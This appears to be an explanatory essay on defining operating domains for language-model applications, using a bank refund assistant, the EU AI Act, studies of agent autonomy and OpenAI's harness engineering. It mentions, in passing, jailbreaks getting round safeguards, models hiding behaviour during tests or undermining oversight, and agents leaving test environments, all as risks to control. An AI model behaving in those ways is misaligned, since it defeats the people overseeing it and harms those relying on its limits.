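Software that screens eyes for diabetic retinopathy has a single task, so its manufacturer can list the patients and the camera it is meant for. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt almost anything a user can put into words. Their developers finish training them before anyone knows all the jobs that banks, hospitals and schoolchildren will use them for.

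### Khlaaf's case for an operating envelope

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that assessing the risk of a general-purpose model requires first defining where it will operate. In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk depends on the likelihood and severity of that harm, which both vary with the use. A model that makes up one legal citation in fifty may not matter to a novelist, but it could cause a lawyer to lose a case. General-purpose models have so many uses, each with its own hazards, that Khlaaf calls evaluating their risk "intractable". Aviation authorities avoid this problem because they certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle.

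Khlaaf also rejects the idea that a model is safe if it does what its developers intended. A system can meet its specification perfectly and still hurt people, so an assessor has to look at the people and property around it. She therefore proposes an ODD for AI systems, with five categories:

- **Application:** the field in which an organisation uses the system, such as health, law or finance. Each intended use needs its own risk assessment.
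- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, including the people who use the system, label its data, supervise it or are the subject of its decisions.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data, the model or the user interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, language, race and others, because many known harms fall unequally.
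- **Assets:** money, data, computing equipment, staff and anything else the organisation could lose.

Assessors look for hazards in combinations of the categories. Khlaaf's baseline lists contain 8 kinds of people, 6 vectors, 19 characteristics and 7 assets, which makes 6,384 combinations for one field and 108,528 for all 17. In one sample entry, a program that classifies skin cancers may miss a cancer in a patient who is not white because its training data included too few images of some skin tones. Khlaaf rates the severity of this hazard as critical and its occurrence as probable.

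Khlaaf's categories differ from a car's ODD, which lists permitted conditions. Race and money are things to protect, and a hospital would not want its program to "exit its domain" whenever a Black patient arrived. The categories work better as a checklist for finding hazards than as a boundary for software to enforce, so someone still has to write down the permitted values. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Trail of Bits, the security firm that published her paper, was launching an AI assurance service at the time (*We need a new way to measure AI security*), so it had a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI systems need more assessment.

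### A bank's refund assistant

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers who want a fee refunded. Its domain, with invented limits, might look like this:

| Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Task | Explain a fee, and refund it if the bank's rules allow |
| User | An adult customer who has logged in |
| Language | English or Spanish |
| Input | Typed text, with no attachments |
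| Fee | An overdraft, card or late-payment fee from the last 90 days |
| Amount | Up to $50 a refund and $100 a customer each year |
| Data | This customer's fees and the refund rules, read-only |
| Tools | Refund a fee to the account that paid it; pass the conversation to staff |
| Combined condition | No automatic refund on an account with a fraud alert |

The bank's ordinary software can check most of these rows. It records who has logged in, when the bank charged the fee and whether there is a fraud alert, and it can block a $60 refund regardless of the model's output. Khlaaf's categories help to find hazards inside the domain. For example, language is one of the protected characteristics she lists, so the bank should test whether the assistant rejects valid claims more often when customers write in their second language.

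The task row is harder to enforce. A customer might write, "You charged me a late fee, but my ex-husband has been using my card." The fee, the amount and the user are all within limits, but the second half suggests fraud or abuse, which staff should handle. The assistant has to detect this domain exit from the message's meaning. A language model should catch more such messages than a keyword list, but it will miss some.

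The fallback is to pass the conversation to staff, and the bank has to plan for days when many customers need staff at once. If a software error charged 50,000 people the wrong fee, the staff could be as overwhelmed as Waymo's remote operators were during the San Francisco power cut.

### An open chatbot

Suppose a company offers the same model to the public as a chatbot for any purpose. The company can still fill in some rows by limiting the service to certain countries, languages and ages, and by deciding which tools the chatbot may use. But the task row would have to read something like "any lawful request", and a tester could not tell whether a set of tests covers that.

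By the 3/*p* rule, the bank needs about 3,000 fee conversations without a serious error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the chatbot had 10,000 distinct kinds of task, showing the same for each would take 30 million conversations, and users would keep inventing new kinds.

The chatbot also lacks information about its surroundings. A nurse, a worried parent and a person considering suicide could all ask for the highest safe dose of a sedative in the same words, but they need different answers. The relevant conditions include who is asking and why, which the chatbot may not be able to tell from the message. A car that cannot measure the depth of a flood can at least stop, but a chatbot that refused to answer whenever it was unsure who was asking would be of little use to the nurse.

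The company might define the domain by listing what it forbids, such as help with making weapons. This permissive definition sets useful limits on users, but it would also commit the company to handling every other request properly. It would be more honest to name a few tasks the company has tested, such as translation between certain languages, and promise nothing about the rest. Users might still overlook the difference between tested and untested tasks, because they enter both in the same text box.

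### Attaching the domain to the application

One objection to ODDs for language models is that no measurement separates one kind of request from another as clearly as a geofence separates two streets. For example, "Why did you charge me twice?" is a question about a fee, while "Are you allowed to charge me twice?" is a request for legal advice.

The bank can respond by placing its strictest limits on things with clear boundaries, such as the payments the assistant's tools can make. These limits hold however cleverly a customer phrases a request. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, and in 1 in 1,000 a customer talks it into an improper payment. If it can only refund fees of up to $50, the bank loses at most $5,000 a month. If it could transfer up to $10,000 to any account, the same 100 failures could cost $1 million.

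Limits on tools do not control what the assistant writes. If it wrongly tells 100 customers that they cannot dispute a fee, it harms them without using a tool. The bank can reduce this risk by using fixed wording for legal rights and having staff check a sample of answers, but this part of the domain will remain less certain than the payment limit.

Users can also change the task, which passengers in a driverless taxi cannot do. A bank customer, for example, can ask the refund assistant for help with a tax return. Attaching the domain to the application instead of the model solves this problem, much as SAE attaches an ODD to one feature of a car. The tax question is then outside the refund assistant's domain, even if the model could answer it well. If a manager starts using the same software to decide who gets a loan, the bank has a new application and needs a new assessment.

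Companies may find that rule hard to follow. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies often adapt one another's models and combine parts from several suppliers, which makes it unclear where one company's responsibility ends. They found little practical guidance on drawing these boundaries. Most organisations also do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

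Another objection is that a general-purpose model can do more than its assigned task. The model inside the refund assistant can probably write a convincing fraudulent email, which the care-home robot that rides in lifts cannot do. Taking away the model's tools does not remove that ability. A small model trained only on refunds would have fewer abilities to misuse, but it might also fail to understand the message about the ex-husband. The bank needs a model with some ability beyond refunds so that it can recognise requests outside the domain.

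### Safety arguments for general-purpose models

In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion about where to put the protections. They begin by arguing that a general-purpose model should meet a higher standard of assurance than any one of its applications, because it supports many of them. But the model's hazards depend on the application, so its developer can give it only very general protections, such as rules about honesty or avoiding harm.

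Applying such rules correctly requires knowledge of the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model asked to rewrite some text, which may be helping a non-native speaker or helping someone plagiarise. They conclude that general constraints cannot provide automatic protection or assurance, and that developers should instead give application builders the software connections they need to add their own guards. For cars, they had proposed guards for micro-ODDs, but a guard also needs a known setting.

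They argue in part that language models work by statistical association and do not understand the world. The plagiarism example does not depend on this disputed claim, because a human editor who received the same text by post would not know its purpose either. A more intelligent model would help only if it could get more information, for example by asking the user.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also argues that safety depends on context. Its balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) safety case has linked parts covering ethics, the whole system and each AI model within it. The system part must show that the system is safe both inside and outside its operating context. For a general-purpose model, however, the argument proceeds by capability. The developer has to show either that the model cannot cause a given unacceptable outcome or that controls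 reduce the risk enough.

The exception covers abilities that are worrying in any setting, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight. Habli and colleagues want developers to establish with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, then assess the remaining risks once they know the application. A bank can check thousands of refund conversations, but it could not rule out these behaviours itself, because it has neither the expertise nor the access to find out whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

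Dividing the work this way makes the bank's safety case depend on the developer's evidence, which may be weak. Habli and colleagues cite tests by the British and American AI safety institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model since replaced. The institutes found that jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, could make Claude 3.5 Sonnet assist with potentially harmful requests.

Developers also tend to measure a model's capabilities rather than its risk. An American aviation rule limits risk directly, allowing failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers more often set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. Crossing a threshold can show that a model might help someone make a weapon, but not how many people would try or what else would stop them.

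### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and AI models separately. Much of how the Act treats a system depends on its intended purpose, defined as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents all count as evidence of that purpose. A company therefore cannot easily advertise a system for choosing job applicants and disclaim that use in the manual.

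A system's purpose helps determine which duties apply. The refund assistant would probably face only light ones, such as telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system. If the bank used the same model to assess people's creditworthiness, the system would normally count as high-risk and need risk management, documentation and human oversight under rules that the EU is phasing in. A company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. This is stricter than American practice with medical devices used outside their label.

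The Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that do not depend on a particular purpose. The developer must document the model and give companies that build on it the information they need. The most capable models count as posing "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Bloomfield and Rushby list additional duties for these models, including evaluations, adversarial testing, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents.

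The Act thus comes close to the division that Habli and colleagues recommend, although it does not require a full ODD for every application. One weakness is that providers choose how to describe their products. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit the definitions in such classification schemes to reduce their duties. Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt the codes of practice that developers can use to show compliance. They argue that other industries moved from such codes to safety cases because they learned from experience to start from the hazards of a specific system in a specific environment.

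### How much freedom companies give their agents

Companies that deploy agents have often restricted them heavily without using the term ODD. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

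Most of the surveyed agents (68%) carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% carried out fewer than five. People checked the results in 74% of cases. Just over half the agents served a company's own employees, who could catch mistakes more easily than customers. Research prototypes ran for many more steps, which suggests that teams tightened the limits when they deployed agents.

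Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks. It works independently within each step but cannot choose a different goal. Another agent investigates software faults but can only read the live system and write a report for an engineer. Some teams gave an agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks.

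Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately gave up some capability to gain reliability. The interviews support this, but the percentages are less certain. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, so even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%, compared with the reported 68%. The sample was not random, because many participants came through the researchers' professional networks. The study also concentrates on agents that reached users, so it cannot show whether failed projects used similar restrictions just as often.

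Two studies from 2026 suggest that people have been giving coding agents more freedom. Neither repeats the survey, and both cover only Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Half of its turns, the periods of work between a person's messages, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and at least 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

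New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from checking every action to watching for problems, much as a driver supervises a Level 2 car, and they faced the same risk of inattention.

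Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see every check its customers had in place.

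The other study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, while Claude made about 80% of those on how to do it. The average of ten is not comparable to the similar limit in the 2025 survey, since a coding agent may stop after ten actions because it has finished. The study excludes agents that run without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

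### Rebuilding a code repository for agents

Software engineers have also got more from their agents by controlling the agents' environment. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built an internal product without writing any code by hand. In August 2025, three engineers started with an empty repository (the store that holds a project's files and their history) and directed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After five months, the team had grown to seven and the repository held about a million lines of code. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

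Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on the environment, not on Codex's ability. The agent lacked tools, and much of what it needed to know was in chat messages, separate documents or people's heads. The engineers put this information into the repository. They tried a single long instruction file, but it took up context the agent needed for the task and soon went out of date, so they replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that directs the agent to more detailed documents.

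They also gave the agent access to the results of its work. Codex could start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate it through a web browser, take screenshots and search the product's logs. This allowed it to reproduce a fault, fix it and check that the fix had worked. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

To keep the code orderly, the team divided each part of the product into fixed layers and allowed code in one layer to depend only on certain others. Automatic checks rejected any violation with an error message that explained how to fix it. "Agents are most effective in environments with strict boundaries and predictable structure," Lopopolo writes. Codex still copied poor patterns already in the repository, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they set up other Codex tasks to do it.

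The layers and the short instruction file serve much the same purpose as the markers on a warehouse floor. But the markers make up for the limits of a robot that can do little besides move shelves, whereas Codex is already a general programmer and the prepared environment lets it take on longer jobs. Codex itself also wrote most of the documents and checks. If machines can prepare their own surroundings, preparation becomes much cheaper, and companies have less reason to choose between altering a place and using a capable machine.

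OpenAI sells Codex, and the account has no comparison team that used the same agent in an ordinary repository, so the speed estimate is weak evidence of how much the restructuring helped. Lopopolo cautions that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment, and that nobody knows how coherent such a codebase will remain over several years. A commentary also titled *Harness Engineering*, on Martin Fowler's software website, adds that a good harness should direct human effort to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it.

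A harness is the set of instructions and tools around a model. Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua of OpenAI as saying that the company trains its Codex models with their harness present. Developers therefore adapt the model and its harness to each other. This may improve the model's performance in that harness, but testing it in a different one could give a poor estimate of how it will perform.

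### Interfaces built for agents

An agent can use a website by looking at the screen and clicking buttons meant for people. It can also send a request directly to the website's software, much as a robot can call a connected lift. A direct request avoids mistakes such as clicking the wrong button, but somebody has to build the connection.

A common standard saves work, as it does with robots and lifts. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for connecting models to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Some websites also publish plain-text summaries for language models because these are easier to process than pages full of menus and advertisements.

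These interfaces are also a good place to enforce a domain. If the refund assistant worked through the screens that bank staff use, it could reach whatever an employee's account could reach. An interface built for the assistant could include a command to refund a fee but none to transfer money. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed similarly restricted its agent with an interface that hid the details of the live system.

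A shared format can also make it easy to connect too much. An employee can add an email tool to the refund assistant in a few minutes, which gives the assistant a way to send customers' data outside the bank. The new tool changes the domain, so the bank should review it as carefully as a higher refund limit.

### Does a more capable model need fewer limits?

Some limits exist because agents make mistakes, and better models should need fewer of these. Suppose a company wants a 90% chance that an agent finishes a run without an error. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the number of steps *n* must satisfy

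*p*ⁿ ≥ 0.9, so *n* ≤ ln 0.9 ÷ ln *p*.

The company can allow 10 steps at 99% reliability per step and 105 at 99.9%. A tenfold reduction in errors therefore permits runs about ten times as long, and a company that keeps its 10-step limit gives up much of the benefit.

Anthropic believes this is already happening. It argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest runs grew longer steadily rather than jumping with each new model. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic makes money if customers use the agent more freely, but the finding is plausible because companies need time to change their procedures.

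A new model may also need its own testing before anyone relaxes a limit, because it can score higher on average and still fail at tasks the old model handled. Pan and colleagues found that an upgrade could break an agent whose instructions and tests suited the previous model, and that some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one.

Other limits exist because of what an agent could do with its access, and these can matter more as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose a better model makes a tenth as many serious mistakes, and the bank responds by raising the refund limit from $50 to $1,000. If every mistake costs the full limit, the expected loss doubles. People may also check the agent less as it improves. Anthropic found that humans were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly because approving every step of a long job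 is impractical.

A coding agent that becomes better at finding faults in software may also become better at finding them in the software that confines it, whereas a car that becomes better at recognising cyclists does not become better at getting past its geofence. Developers have disclosed cases of agents leaving their test environments. For a highly capable agent, an instruction to stay inside is therefore not enough, and a separate system that the agent cannot change has to enforce the limit.

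When the bank gets a better model, it could reasonably test more languages, more kinds of fee and longer conversations, and widen the limits in those rows of the table if the results are good. It should keep the payment limit in its own software, and raise it only after deciding how much it can afford to lose if the new model fails.
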